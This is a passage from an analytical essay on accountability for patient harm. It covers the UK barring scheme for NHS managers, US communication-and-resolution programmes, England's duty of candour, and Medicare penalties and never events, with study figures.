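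The government has considered two solutions. The barring scheme could cover only managers who are not clinicians, leaving clinicians to their existing regulators. Alternatively, the regulators could discuss each case and send mainly managerial ones to the HCPC. Under the first option, a doctor and an accountant on the same board could receive different penalties for the same act. The second requires regulators to separate clinical from managerial conduct, which is hard when a medical director decides whether a surgeon should keep operating. A director barred from management might also remain free to treat patients, though that could be sensible if the misconduct had nothing to do with clinical skill.

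In the Bristol case, an existing regulator held a hospital's chief executive to account. In 1998 the General Medical Council struck off John Roylance, a doctor by training, for failing to act on warnings about children's heart surgery, even though he had done none of the operations. He argued that such matters were for the specialists, and he lost his appeal. The council had power over him only because he was a doctor.

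The regulatory gap that Bevan Brittan and others describe between clinicians and managers is real but narrower than it sounds. The three executives whom Thirlwall criticised most at Chester had all trained as doctors or nurses. Professional regulation did not prevent the failures there, which is a reason not to expect too much from extending it to other managers.

### Whether good candidates would stay away

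Hospitals already struggle to recruit leaders. General Gordon Messenger, who reviewed NHS leadership in 2022, told the Thirlwall Inquiry that too many people reach senior posts without proven skills, while capable people never get the chance. If the threat of a ban deterred good candidates, patients could end up with worse managers.

The government argues that a barring list deters fewer people than a register because it places no extra requirement on honest applicants. This is probably true of the average post, but the most exposed jobs are at failing hospitals, where a new chief executive takes over understaffed wards, angry families and a backlog of complaints. An experienced manager might reasonably prefer a hospital that is already doing well. The government expects some vexatious complaints, and the HCPC could make these jobs less daunting by dismissing weak complaints quickly and judging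 managers on what they did after they arrived.

Nobody can measure this effect yet because the scheme has not begun. Researchers could compare the number and experience of applicants for senior posts before and after it starts, looking separately at hospitals in difficulty. They should also check whether people choose jobs just below the level the scheme covers.

### Poor decisions made in good faith

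If the directors at Stafford had faced the planned barring scheme, falsifying waiting times or punishing nurses who reported it would have been clear grounds for a ban, provided the HCPC could show that a director was personally involved. It would have been much harder to justify a ban for cutting 150 posts. The directors could have said that they had honestly tried to balance the budget, as the NHS required, and had underestimated the effect on patients. The government's examples of misconduct so far do not cover such an honest mistake, even if many patients suffer.

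Protecting managers who make honest mistakes is consistent with how just culture treats nurses. If a hospital should console a nurse who misreads a label, it would be odd to end a manager's career over a sincere misjudgement about staffing. But cutting nursing posts without asking what will happen to patients is more like at-risk behaviour, for which Marx recommends coaching. A barring list has no equivalent to coaching, especially if the HCPC can only ban people or take no action.

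The fit and proper person test covers serious mismanagement, so in principle it could apply to the Stafford cuts, but the hospital decides who passes. The barring scheme would have an independent judge and a real penalty, but a narrower test. An honest but seriously incompetent director could therefore escape both. Kark's standards of competence are likely to help more with such directors than the threat of a ban, because the standards apply before a director takes charge of a hospital.

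The scheme will also exclude some of the people who put pressure on hospitals. Francis found that regional and national bodies had contributed to the failures at Stafford. The government is abolishing NHS England and moving its work into the Department of Health and Social Care, and *Leading the NHS* says that NHS England's managers will therefore fall outside the scheme. A director who cuts a ward's staff to meet a savings target could be investigated, but the official who set the target could not.

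## Disclosure, apology and compensation for harmed patients

Banning a hospital director may protect future patients, but it doesn't help a patient who has already been harmed. She will probably want to know what happened and may need money for further treatment or lost wages. The hospital can owe her an explanation and compensation even when nobody deserves punishment. If a nurse skipped a broken barcode scanner and gave her the wrong drug, managers might only coach the nurse, but the hospital could still explain the injury, apologise and compensate her.

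American hospitals traditionally said little after an injury and denied fault if the patient sued. Some have since adopted voluntary communication-and-resolution programs, in which they disclose harm, investigate it, apologise and offer compensation where care was substandard. Since 2014, England's duty of candour has required hospitals to disclose serious harm and apologise for it, but not to offer compensation.

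### From the first report to an offer

Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar whom Healio (2017) quotes, describes a process that hospitals run together with their liability insurers. For the patient who got the wrong drug, it would go roughly as follows:

1. Someone reports the injury. This can be a member of staff, the patient, a relative or the patient's lawyer.
2. A clinician soon meets the patient, tells her what the hospital knows so far and says when she will hear more. The clinician expresses regret but avoids guessing at the cause.
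3. Investigators gather the facts, and reviewers judge whether the care met the standard expected of competent professionals and whether any lapse caused the harm.
4. The hospital explains its conclusions to her.
5. It apologises. If the care was substandard, the apology accepts responsibility.
6. If substandard care caused the harm, the hospital or its insurer offers compensation without waiting for a lawsuit.
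7. The hospital fixes the scanner, or whatever else contributed, and tells her what it has changed.

According to *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, MedStar Health introduced a version of this at ten hospitals in 2014, and its version also includes care for the staff involved.

The patient's compensation depends mostly on the third step, in which reviewers judge the care. The hospital can therefore pay her without deciding whether the nurse was reckless. If the reviewers find that the care was adequate, she gets an explanation but no money. She may never see the analysis behind that decision, because American law can keep it privileged. Doctors worry that a court will treat an apology as a confession. Some places have passed apology laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice case.

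### The University of Michigan's results

Many risk managers expected disclosing errors to be expensive. Most patients injured by poor care never sue, and learning about an error might prompt some to do so. A forecasting model published in 2007 supported this fear.

The University of Michigan Health System began admitting errors and offering compensation in July 2001. In *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation*, Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010) analysed 1,131 claims from 1995 to 2007. They counted any request for compensation as a claim, including cases that began when the hospital disclosed an error.

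| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month, per 100,000 patient visits and discharges | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits a month, per 100,000 patient visits and discharges | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Claims that ended in payment, per year | 53.2 | 31.7 |
| Liability costs per $1,000 of hospital revenue | $18.91 | $7.78 |
| Part of those costs paid to patients | $16.64 | $6.90 |
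| Part of those costs spent on lawyers and experts | $2.26 | $0.88 |

Most of the change came from lawsuits, which became rarer and whose average cost fell from about $406,000 to $228,000. Claims that never reached a court fell by about a quarter, though that drop could be due to chance.

The study had no comparison hospital. Michigan had capped some damages in 1994 and required patients to give six months' notice before suing, and claims were falling across the state in the later years of the study. Kachalia and colleagues point out that the hospital's costs from 2003 to 2008 were about 39 per cent below what its actuaries had predicted. That is some evidence for the programme, but a forecast based on the hospital's own past is a poor substitute for a comparison with a similar hospital that kept the old approach.

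The programme was also easier to run at Michigan because the university employs nearly all the doctors and owns the company that insures them, so one organisation decides whether to settle and keeps any savings. Where the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the hospital have separate insurers, any of the three could hold up an offer.

About seven-eighths of the fall in liability costs was money that patients no longer received, and the rest was saved on lawyers and experts. Even if all 35 claims still open when the study ended had led to payment, the hospital would have paid about 30 per cent fewer people a year than before. Kachalia and colleagues suggest several harmless explanations, such as fewer injuries or patients who were satisfied with an honest account, but they also accept that the hospital may not have disclosed every error. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, so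 it does not show whether patients were better off.

### Massachusetts hospitals and their peers

*Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism* (Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, 2017) followed individual patients. The study covered 989 events at six hospitals between 2013 and 2015, according to HealthyWomen's *Apologies go long way when medical errors occur*. The hospitals concluded that the patient did not qualify for compensation in 91 per cent of these events. The median payment to the other patients was $75,000, and only 5 per cent of all the events led to a malpractice claim or lawsuit.

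So most of the work in such a programme is explaining injuries that reviewers do not attribute to poor care. The low rate of claims is encouraging but doesn't show that the programme prevented claims, since most injured patients did not sue under the old approach either.

Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018) dealt with that problem in *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims*, by comparing trends at participating hospitals with those at similar hospitals without a programme. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs were better at some participating hospitals, other outcomes did not change significantly, and no hospital did worse.

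This is the best evidence on cost, because a change in state law or in lawyers' habits would have affected both groups. It supports a more modest conclusion than the Michigan figures do. Hospitals can probably be honest with patients without ruining their finances, but they should not count on cutting their costs by more than half. The participants, which included two large teaching hospitals and several smaller ones in the same system, had all chosen to take part, so a hospital whose managers resent the programme might get worse results.

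### Whether care became safer

Supporters of these programmes also expect them to prevent harm, because a hospital that investigates an injury promptly can fix the cause long before a lawsuit would have ended. Hickson, Boothman and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths*, argue that such investigations are more likely to uncover unsafe systems and disruptive colleagues if leaders are willing to act on what they learn. Gerald Hickson built Vanderbilt's peer-messaging programmes and Richard Boothman helped to build Michigan's disclosure programme, so they know the subject well but are not neutral.

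There is very little evidence on whether communication-and-resolution programmes reduce harm to patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Communication-and-resolution programs can cut liability claims* reports experts' view that the 2018 study did not prove a link to safety. A later review, *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims*, found 17 studies of ways to reduce complaints and claims, five of them about these programmes. None of the 17 measured illness or death among patients. A fall in lawsuits is poor evidence of fewer injuries, because a hospital that communicates better can be sued less while injuring just as many patients.

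Michigan staff reported 2,660 incidents in the 2001 financial year and 15,650 in 2008, although they knew that a report could lead to a disclosure and a payment. Reports had already risen sevenfold in the three years before the programme began, so it cannot explain all of the increase, but disclosure plainly did not deter staff from reporting.

Researchers could learn much more from a study in which hospitals introduced the programme at randomly chosen dates. Throughout the study, reviewers would search patient records for preventable injuries, as Bates and colleagues did in Massachusetts.

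### What harmed patients want

In 1994 Charles Vincent and colleagues published a survey of 227 British patients and relatives who were taking legal action. Many wanted money, but they also wanted an explanation, an admission of responsibility and some assurance that the same thing would not happen to someone else.

American hospitals with these programmes have met some of those wishes better than others. Jennifer Moore, Marie Bismark and Michelle Mello (2017) interviewed 30 patients and relatives and 10 staff at three hospitals. Eighteen of the 30 found the process positive overall. They valued telling their story to the doctor without interruption. Sixteen thought their compensation was adequate, but 17 said the hospital had not been forthcoming enough with its offer. The hospitals did worst at explaining what they were doing to prevent another injury, which 24 of the 30 had heard nothing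 about.

If a hospital has changed something, telling the patient takes almost no effort. When she hears nothing, it may therefore be because nobody thought to call her, or because there was nothing to tell her. A sample of thirty people at three hospitals is too small to show how common either is, but a hospital could easily check its own cases.

Even a well-run programme may leave people unsatisfied. *Measuring how healthcare organizations respond after patients experience harm* (2025) suggests that "reconciliation" might eventually replace "resolution" in the programmes' name, because some people never feel that what happened to them is resolved. It cites evidence that the programmes may reduce patients' distress and restore some of their trust, and recommends that hospitals measure these effects. Benjamin and Gallagher write in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and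 transparency* (2026) that 25 years of effort have shown how hard it is to make honest disclosure reliable. People who have made a mistake tend to play it down and hope it will be forgotten.

### England's duty of candour

A voluntary programme reaches only the patients of hospitals that choose to have one, whereas England's duty of candour applies to every health and social care provider registered with the Care Quality Commission. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings of the call for evidence on the statutory duty of candour* (2024), the duty applies when an unintended or unexpected incident happens during regulated care and a healthcare professional reasonably thinks that it has caused, or might cause, death or at least moderate harm, including psychological harm.

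The provider must then tell the patient or family in person, apologise, explain what it knows and describe any further enquiries. It must offer them practical and emotional support. Afterwards it must send a written account and the results of those enquiries.

| | US communication-and-resolution program | England's duty of candour |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Does the care have to be substandard? | For compensation, yes | No |
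| Compensation | The hospital offers it | The patient has to claim it separately |
| If the hospital stays silent | The patient may sue, if she finds out | The regulator may fine or prosecute it |

The duty is broader than an American offer of compensation because it does not depend on fault, but a professional still has to judge whether an incident qualifies. Under the Care Quality Commission's *Regulation 20* (2022) guidance, harm may fall outside the duty if treatment went as intended and expected. Staff can easily misread this as an exemption for any known complication.

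That happened in Plymouth, where Elsie Woodfield, 91, died after an endoscopy, an examination with a camera on a flexible tube. The law firm Mills & Reeve explains that the hospital had a candour policy but did not apply it, because her death was a recognised complication of the procedure. Her family did not get a prompt apology or a full account. In September 2020 the Care Quality Commission (2020) announced that a court had fined the hospital £1,600, in the first prosecution of its kind. Costs and a surcharge brought the total to £12,565.

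### Few prosecutions and small fines

By December 2024 the commission had successfully prosecuted five providers for breaching the duty, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Health Services* (2024). Only two of them, Plymouth and the private company Spire, ran hospitals. The fines for candour offences totalled £10,700, slightly less than Plymouth alone had paid in court costs. About Manchester's *Manchester care provider fined after failure of duty of care to patient* reports a further case, in which a court fined a nursing home £1,125 after it had not told a family about a resident's worsening pressure sore and had apologised almost three years late.

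The commission can also issue fixed penalties without going to court. Published counts of these penalties differ. HCR Law's *Duty of candour* reports 17 between 2019 and 2022, at an average of £1,250. Parallel Parliament reproduces figures that the commission gave ministers, which show only four from 2014 to 2023. A large hospital would barely notice a penalty of that size. Managers may care more about the publicity, but they can expect to avoid it if enforcement is this rare.

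The government's review suggests that hospitals comply less often than the small number of cases might imply. Only 23 per cent of respondents thought that providers correctly follow the duty when an incident occurs. The figure was 39 per cent among health and care professionals, 4 per cent among patients and zero among family members. 94 per cent of patients, but 27 per cent of professionals, disagreed that providers engage meaningfully and compassionately with the people affected. One person wrote that eight months after their father's death they still did not know who had been looking after him that night.

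The review received only 261 responses, and people with a grievance were probably more likely to reply, so its percentages can't be used to estimate how often hospitals comply. It is still telling that most of the professionals would not say their own sector follows the law. Respondents also described template letters, which suggests that some hospitals meet the legal requirements but seem cold to patients. A regulator can check that a hospital sent a letter, but would find it hard to penalise the hospital for insincerity.

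The Countess of Chester Hospital was already under the duty of candour when it kept parents uninformed for years. It also failed to ask for their consent before sharing information with outside experts, according to the health secretary's statement for the Department of Health and Social Care. The hospital's absence from the list of prosecutions is part of the case for making managers personally responsible for candour.

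The department published the responses before a final decision on the duty. AvMA, a charity for harmed patients, was still waiting for that decision after a separate consultation on managers had closed in 2025, according to its page *Duty of candour*.

### When a hospital keeps only the cheap steps

No inspector checks American programmes, so a hospital can skip any step. An apology costs little and may prevent a lawsuit, while an early offer of compensation can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A hospital interested mainly in saving money would therefore apologise to every harmed patient and pay only those who hired a lawyer.

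*Case Outcomes in a Communication-and-Resolution Program in New York Hospitals* provides some evidence of such a pattern. It reports that hospitals handled injuries well when care had been adequate, but were less consistent in offering compensation when care had been inadequate. The study does not establish that they were trying to save money. Insurers may have disagreed, or staff may have been unsure how to value an injury, though the reason matters less to a patient who was owed an offer and never got one.

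A programme can also look successful when some patients have not received money they were due. Patient Safety Solutions describes a study by LeCraw and colleagues at a health system in Tennessee, where average new claims fell by two-thirds after a programme began. Apology alone resolved 43 per cent of the cases in which medical error had caused an injury. Some of those patients may have had minor injuries and wanted nothing more, but others may not have known that they could ask for money.

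Most of the evaluations measure claims and costs, which cannot reveal this problem because both improve when a hospital underpays. A more useful measure would be the share of patients harmed by substandard care who received an offer before they asked for one. Hospitals already have this information, since their own reviewers decide which patients qualify. It would be better still if outsiders rechecked a sample of the cases in which reviewers found the care adequate, because hospitals have an interest in judging their own care favorably. In Massachusetts, hospitals decided that nine out of ten events did not qualify.

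### Negotiating without a lawyer

Patients also have to decide whether an offer is fair, often while still ill and negotiating with professionals who value injuries. HealthyWomen compares the median payment of $75,000 in Massachusetts with about $225,000 for patients nationwide who won malpractice lawsuits in 2015. The difference does not prove that the hospitals underpaid, because people seldom sue over minor injuries.

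Suppose a hospital offers a patient $75,000, and a court would award her $225,000 if she sued and won. Her lawyer would keep a third of the award, so she would be left with $150,000 if she won and nothing if she lost. On average, the offer is worth more than suing only if her chance of winning is below one half. She cannot easily estimate that chance without a lawyer, and it is probably higher than usual if the hospital has just told her that her care was substandard. But if she accepts the offer, she will get the money much sooner and will not have to testify. A patient with urgent bills might sensibly accept less to be paid sooner, but it should be her decision and she should understand what she is giving up.

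Hospitals could encourage patients to get independent advice before signing, and pay for it. This need not make the discussion adversarial. Moore and her colleagues interviewed 40 people, including staff, and 35 thought it helped to involve the patient's lawyer. Kachalia and colleagues found that many lawyers in Michigan charged by the hour once the hospital had admitted an error, which usually costs the patient less than giving the lawyer a share of the compensation.

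### Payments that leave no record of the doctor

Congress created the National Practitioner Data Bank, a confidential federal database, in the 1980s so that doctors could not escape their record by moving to another state. Anyone who makes a malpractice payment on behalf of a doctor or nurse after a written demand for money must report the doctor or nurse to the database. American hospitals must check it when they appoint a doctor and every two years afterwards.

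Michigan usually settled in the institution's name, so the data bank rarely received a report about an individual. Kachalia and colleagues describe this as common practice where a hospital employs its own doctors. They suspect that doctors elsewhere would be less willing to settle without this protection. A doctor who expects a permanent entry in a federal database has a strong reason to deny the error, and the patient may then wait years for an explanation.

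For many injuries, leaving the individual out of the report is also fairer. The data bank records a payment whether the injury was caused by a reckless surgeon or by a hospital that ignored a broken scanner. If the hospital accepts that its equipment caused the injury, a report naming a nurse would mislead her next employer.

A surgeon's patients could receive six such payments, each of them reasonable, and another hospital searching the data bank might still find no record of them. Michigan partly solved this problem by keeping a full claims history for everyone involved and disclosing it where required. That protects patients elsewhere only if the next employer asks for the history and Michigan gives a complete answer.

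Congress could close most of this gap, while still protecting clinicians who make isolated errors, by requiring hospitals to report any clinician with several payments within a few years, regardless of whom the settlements named. This threshold would produce some false alarms, and surgeons who take the riskiest patients would reach it sooner. The next hospital a reported surgeon applies to should therefore examine the surgeon's results rather than reject the application because of the report.

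## Financial penalties on hospitals for preventable harm

Compensation costs a hospital money only if an injured patient finds out what happened and somebody agrees to pay her. Insurers and governments can penalize hospitals for harm more directly, by refusing to pay for avoidable complications or by cutting payments to hospitals that have too many. This gives the hospital a reason to repair its scanners and hire enough nurses, without anyone having to decide whether a particular nurse or manager deserves a sanction. American hospitals have faced these penalties since 2008. England used a smaller version and dropped it in 2018.

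### Which events belong on the list

A payer first needs a list of events that it can fairly hold against a hospital. The National Quality Forum, an American non-profit that sets standards for measuring care, published an influential list called Serious Reportable Events in 2002. Most people call the entries "never events". They include surgery on the wrong part of the body and sponges left inside patients.

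The Forum wanted events that were serious, identifiable and largely preventable. A serious event justifies a full investigation. Hospitals cannot easily dispute whether an identifiable event happened. They will agree that a surgeon left a sponge in an abdomen, for example, but might argue for months about whether a diagnosis came late. And it is reasonable to hold a hospital responsible only for events it could have prevented.

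The Joint Commission and National Quality Forum's *Aligning Patient Safety Event Reporting* (2026) lists the 28 events in the current version. Nine, including wrong-site surgery, count whatever the outcome. The other 19 count only if they seriously harmed the patient and the hospital could probably have avoided them by following accepted standards of care. Some of these are much harder to identify than a sponge left inside a patient. For example, two reviewers could easily disagree about whether a case involved "unrecognized clinical deterioration".

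More than 30 states use the list in their reporting rules or policies. The Joint Commission will adopt it in January 2027, though hospitals will still choose whether to report events to the Commission. The list does not include fines, so payers had to add them.

### No extra payment since 2008

Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, pays hospitals a fixed price for each admission based on the diagnosis. Complications can move a patient into a higher-paying category. Before 2008, a hospital could therefore be paid more for a patient if it gave her an infection.

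In the Deficit Reduction Act of 2005, Congress told Medicare to stop paying extra for certain complications. Wald, Richard and colleagues (2012), in *Chief nursing officers' perspectives on Medicare's hospital-acquired conditions non-payment policy*, describe these complications as "reasonably" preventable, a looser standard than "never". Since October 2008, when a patient develops a listed condition in the hospital, Medicare has paid as though the patient did not have it.

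Suppose Medicare pays $10,000 for an operation without complications and $14,000 for one with them. If a patient develops a severe pressure ulcer in hospital, the rule means the hospital receives $10,000 and bears the cost of treating the ulcer. But if she also has a heart problem that justifies the higher price by itself, the hospital still receives $14,000. Many older patients have such a problem, so the rule often costs a hospital less than it seems to.

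Medicare's list includes some never events, such as transfusions of incompatible blood. It also includes falls and catheter infections, which are far more common and cannot be eliminated even by a careful hospital.

### How Medicare scores hospitals for the 1 per cent cut

The second mechanism, the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program, began in October 2014, the start of fiscal year 2015. It cuts Medicare payments to the worst-scoring quarter of hospitals by 1 per cent. The cut applies to all "fee-for-service" discharges, according to *Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program*, a page from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Medicare pays for these hospital stays directly instead of through a private plan, and most of the patients had none of the conditions that the program penalizes.

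CMS calculates the score as follows:

1. It takes six measures. One combines several complications that appear in hospitals' bills, such as pressure ulcers and blood clots after surgery. The others are bloodstream infections from central lines, urinary infections from catheters, infections after colon surgery or hysterectomy, and infections with two bacteria, MRSA and *Clostridium difficile*.
2. For each infection, it divides the number of cases by the number it would predict for that hospital.
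3. It replaces extreme results with the value at the 5th or 95th percentile, so that one freak result cannot dominate.
4. It converts each result into a *z*-score, (result − average) ÷ standard deviation, which shows how far the hospital is from the average.
5. It averages the *z*-scores, giving each measure equal weight, and penalises every hospital above the 75th percentile.

In a worked example from CMS, Hospital A's six measures contribute −0.0566, −0.1283, −0.3076, 0.3246, 0.1184 and −0.0287, which add up to −0.0782. That total is below the cut-off, so the hospital is not penalized. Each contribution is one-sixth of a *z*-score, so Hospital A is almost two standard deviations worse than average on its fourth measure, but better results on other measures offset this.

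A small hospital's score can depend entirely on one measure. The California Hospital Association explains that CMS scores hospitals on whichever measures have usable data, even if there is only one. A hospital that doesn't submit infection data and has no waiver gets the worst possible score for that measure.

### What a penalty costs, and why a quarter always pay

A hospital with $200 million in affected payments loses 1 per cent of that, or $2 million, if its score is above the cut-off. The penalty is the same whether its score is just above the cut-off or the worst in the country, and a hospital just below the cut-off loses nothing. Most penalties are smaller than $2 million. Gai (2025), in *Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures*, puts the total at more than $300 million a year, which comes to roughly $400,000 for each penalised hospital.

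The number of hospitals above the line does not depend on how safe they are, because CMS compares them with one another. In this invented example there are four hospitals and one measure, and every hospital halves its infections:

| Hospital | Infections per 1,000 patients | *z*-score | Infections after halving | *z*-score after halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1.34 | 4 | 1.34 |
| B | 6 | 0.45 | 3 | 0.45 |
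| C | 4 | −0.45 | 2 | −0.45 |
| D | 2 | −1.34 | 1 | −1.34 |

Halving every rate also halves the average and the standard deviation, so the scores stay the same. Hospital A pays both times, even though its halved rate equals the original rate for which Hospital C paid nothing. CMS could avoid this by setting a fixed standard in advance, as Vanderbilt did with its hand-hygiene targets. CMS would then collect no penalties if every hospital met the standard.

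The penalty also comes long after the harm. For fiscal year 2018, CMS used billing data from as early as July 2014, so a complication that month could reduce the hospital's payments more than three years later, when the ward might have new managers.

### Whether non-payment reduced infections

Researchers have tested the 2008 rule more carefully. In *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals*, Lee, Kleinman and colleagues (2012) followed 398 hospitals or health systems from January 2006 to March 2011. They examined whether the trends in two infections on Medicare's list changed, and compared them with the trend in pneumonia among patients on ventilators, which was not on the list.

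All three infections were already becoming rarer before the rule, and the trends hardly changed afterwards. The rate ratio, where 1 means no change, was 1.00 for bloodstream infections from central lines, 1.03 for urinary infections from catheters and 0.99 for pneumonia, and none of these differed significantly from 1. Hospitals with many Medicare patients, which had the most to lose, did no better than the rest.

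This is fairly strong evidence because the infection counts came from a national surveillance network rather than from bills, so a change in billing habits could not have hidden an effect. But hospitals knew in advance that the rule was coming, and any that acted early would have made a change in October 2008 harder to see.

Teresa Waters and colleagues reached a different result in 2015, using data on nursing quality from 1,381 hospitals. The trend in both catheter-related infections improved by about 10 per cent after the rule, while pressure ulcers and falls with injuries did not improve. Waters and colleagues thought hospitals had responded where there was good evidence about how to prevent the harm. That is plausible, but Peter Pronovost's checklist for inserting catheters was spreading through American hospitals in the same years. Medicare's list included all four conditions, so the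 study had no unpenalised condition to help separate the effect of the rule from that of the checklist.

### Whether the 1 per cent cut worked

Some studies of the later programme are encouraging at first sight. OR Manager, a trade publication for surgical managers, summarises a University of Michigan analysis of 8.86 million Medicare patients who had surgery between 2009 and 2015. Before the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that created the programme, the rate of the targeted conditions was 13.39 per 1,000 discharges. It fell after the Act, and again after CMS announced the programme in 2013. Deaths within 30 days did not fall after the announcement, but this is weak evidence against a benefit, because so few patients had these complications that even a large reduction in them would barely change the death rate.

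Other comparisons found no evidence that the penalties improved safety. Patient Safety Learning's *Hospital Acquired Condition Reduction Program is not associated with additional patient safety* describes a study by Sheetz and colleagues of surgical patients in a Michigan clinical registry from 2010 to 2018. Safety did not improve beyond the existing trend. Gai compared infections after colon surgery and hysterectomy, which count towards the penalty, with infections after operations that do not. The differences were small, inconsistent and not statistically significant. For colon surgery, they ranged from about three fewer infections per 1,000 patients to four more, depending on the comparison. The main analysis covered only the first year of penalties, but adding data from 2016 and 2017 produced no significant differences either. Gai warns, however, that billing codes identify these infections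 poorly.

These studies tested whether the threat of a penalty made hospitals safer in general. The cut-off for penalties also lets researchers test whether being penalised makes a hospital improve. Hospitals just above the cut-off resemble those just below it, except that they lost money, so any later difference between the two groups is probably due to the penalty. Researchers made this comparison for the programme's first year with data from more than 3,200 hospitals. They estimated that a penalty prevented 0.16 targeted conditions per 1,000 patient episodes, which could easily be chance (95 per cent confidence interval: 0.53 fewer to 0.20 more). Penalised hospitals averaged 2.72 per 1,000, so a reduction of up to about a fifth is still consistent with the data.

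The results may be weak partly because a single penalty covers so many unrelated problems. Kyle Sheetz, who led the Michigan study, says in *Federal program that punishes hospitals may not improve patient outcomes* (University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation) that steps to reduce falls may have nothing to do with steps to reduce bloodstream infections. A hospital needs a separate plan for each problem, and the penalty does not fund any of these plans.

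Even a very effective penalty on these conditions would leave most preventable harm unaffected. The National Quality Forum's *NQF to Update and Harmonize Serious Adverse Event Reporting Criteria* cites federal inspectors who found that 25 per cent of Medicare patients in hospital in October 2018 suffered harm, and that 43 per cent of this harm was preventable.

### Better records or safer patients

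Hospitals produce most of the data that CMS uses to judge them, so a falling rate of harm can reflect a change in how they record it. Suppose a hospital records 100 pressure ulcers a year as having developed in its care, but 40 of those patients already had the ulcer when they arrived and staff had not checked. If the hospital then has nurses examine every patient's skin on admission, its recorded rate falls by 40 per cent, although just as many patients have ulcers.

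That hospital has done nothing wrong, and its new figures are more accurate. Others could go further by recording doubtful cases as present on admission or leaving a complication off the bill. A hospital can also find fewer urinary infections by sending fewer urine samples to the laboratory, which affects surveillance data as well as bills. Official coding changes have a similar effect, so Gai's main analysis stops in September 2015, the month before American hospitals moved to a new set of diagnosis codes.

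The two Michigan studies fit this explanation. Complications fell in Medicare's records of surgical patients, but in the registry, which collects clinical data separately from billing, they fell no faster than before. Coding may explain the difference, but the hospitals in the registry had also already been working together on surgical safety and may have had less room to improve.

Researchers could learn more about whether penalties reduce harm by comparing the number of pressure ulcers that began in hospital with the number recorded on arrival. If the first number falls by 40 and the second rises by 40, the hospital has probably changed how it records ulcers. If only the first number falls, patients are more likely to have benefited. Outside reviewers could also reread a sample of patients' notes, because a complication missing from the bill may still appear there.

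### Which hospitals pay

*Teaching and Safety-Net Hospital Penalization in the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program* (Serpa, Gemeinhardt and colleagues, 2024) covers 3,117 hospitals. Major teaching hospitals that were also safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor patients, were twice as likely to pay a penalty as hospitals that were neither. They may give worse care, but they also tend to admit sicker patients, and the adjustment for this is imperfect.

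Penalised hospitals may also look harder for complications. In 2013 Karl Bilimoria and colleagues showed that hospitals which scanned more patients for blood clots reported more clots, and clots after surgery count towards the penalty. A hospital that rarely scans patients can therefore score better than one that finds and treats their clots. *Measurement matters* (Vsevolozhskaya, Manz and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research in which penalised hospitals had more quality accreditations than others and did better on other measures of care.

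Their own study shows how much the penalties depend on the scoring formula. They scored the same performance data for 1,704 hospitals in 14 states under the rules for each fiscal year from 2015 to 2018. Each set of rules penalised 426 hospitals, but only 169 (40 per cent) of those penalised under the 2016 rules were also penalised under the 2017 rules. Two lists drawn at random would share 25 per cent. Only about 15 per cent of the penalised hospitals were penalised under all four sets of rules.

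Most of the changes came from the measure that combines complications recorded in hospitals' bills. Accidental cuts and punctures during surgery made up as much as 49 per cent of it under the early rules and less than 1 per cent in 2018, when CMS began to account for the severity of each complication. The correction was sensible because many small punctures do little harm. But CMS generally announced such changes after the period it was judging, so hospitals could not have known what to work on.

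The study probably exaggerates the instability for large hospitals. About 60 per cent of the hospitals penalised in the study had reported no infection data, so their scores depended entirely on the measure that changed most. Even so, chief executives in those years could not rely on a penalty, or the absence of one, to tell whether their hospitals had become more dangerous.

### The American rules in 2026

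Both mechanisms remain in force. CMS published hospitals' results for fiscal year 2026 in March and issued the rules for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, in August. The Virginia Department of Health reports that the programme continues with the same 1 per cent cut, and McDermott+'s *CMS releases FY 2027 IPPS final rule* confirms that CMS added no new measures to it. The six measures now have equal weight, so hospitals know the formula while they are treating the patients it covers, but CMS still ranks hospitals against one another.

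### England's never events

The NHS introduced its own list in 2009 with a stricter definition than the American one. A never event had to be "wholly preventable", in that national guidance set out strong barriers against it that every hospital should have in place. The local NHS bodies that bought care could refuse to pay for treatment in which a never event occurred, and for any further care needed to put it right.

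Unlike the 1 per cent cut, this sanction concerned one patient and one known failure, so a hospital could tell why it had lost the money. But hospitals report their own never events, so one that had left a swab inside a patient could avoid the risk of losing its fee by keeping quiet, unless somebody found out. The revised framework that took effect in February 2018 removed the financial sanctions, which national officials thought had reinforced a culture of blame. There seems to be no good study of whether hospitals reported more events as a result, and frequent changes to the list of never events would make the figures hard to compare.

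The larger problem was that many events on the list were not wholly preventable. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, HSSIB's predecessor, concluded this in 2021 after examining ten of its own investigations. NHS England then sorted the whole list by the main way hospitals try to prevent each event.

| Main method of prevention | Examples of never events |
|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Connecting a patient who needs oxygen to an air supply |
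| Replace the hazard | Choosing high-strength midazolam for sedation by mistake |
| Design equipment or buildings to block the error | Falls from poorly restricted windows; necks trapped in bed rails |
| Rely on staff to follow checks | Wrong-site surgery; wrong implants; objects left inside patients |

NHS England counts only the first three methods as strong barriers. Seven of the 18 types of event depend mainly on the fourth, so a surgical team can do everything it should and still have a never event. The label then implies that the team failed, which NHS England accepts is inconsistent with a just culture.

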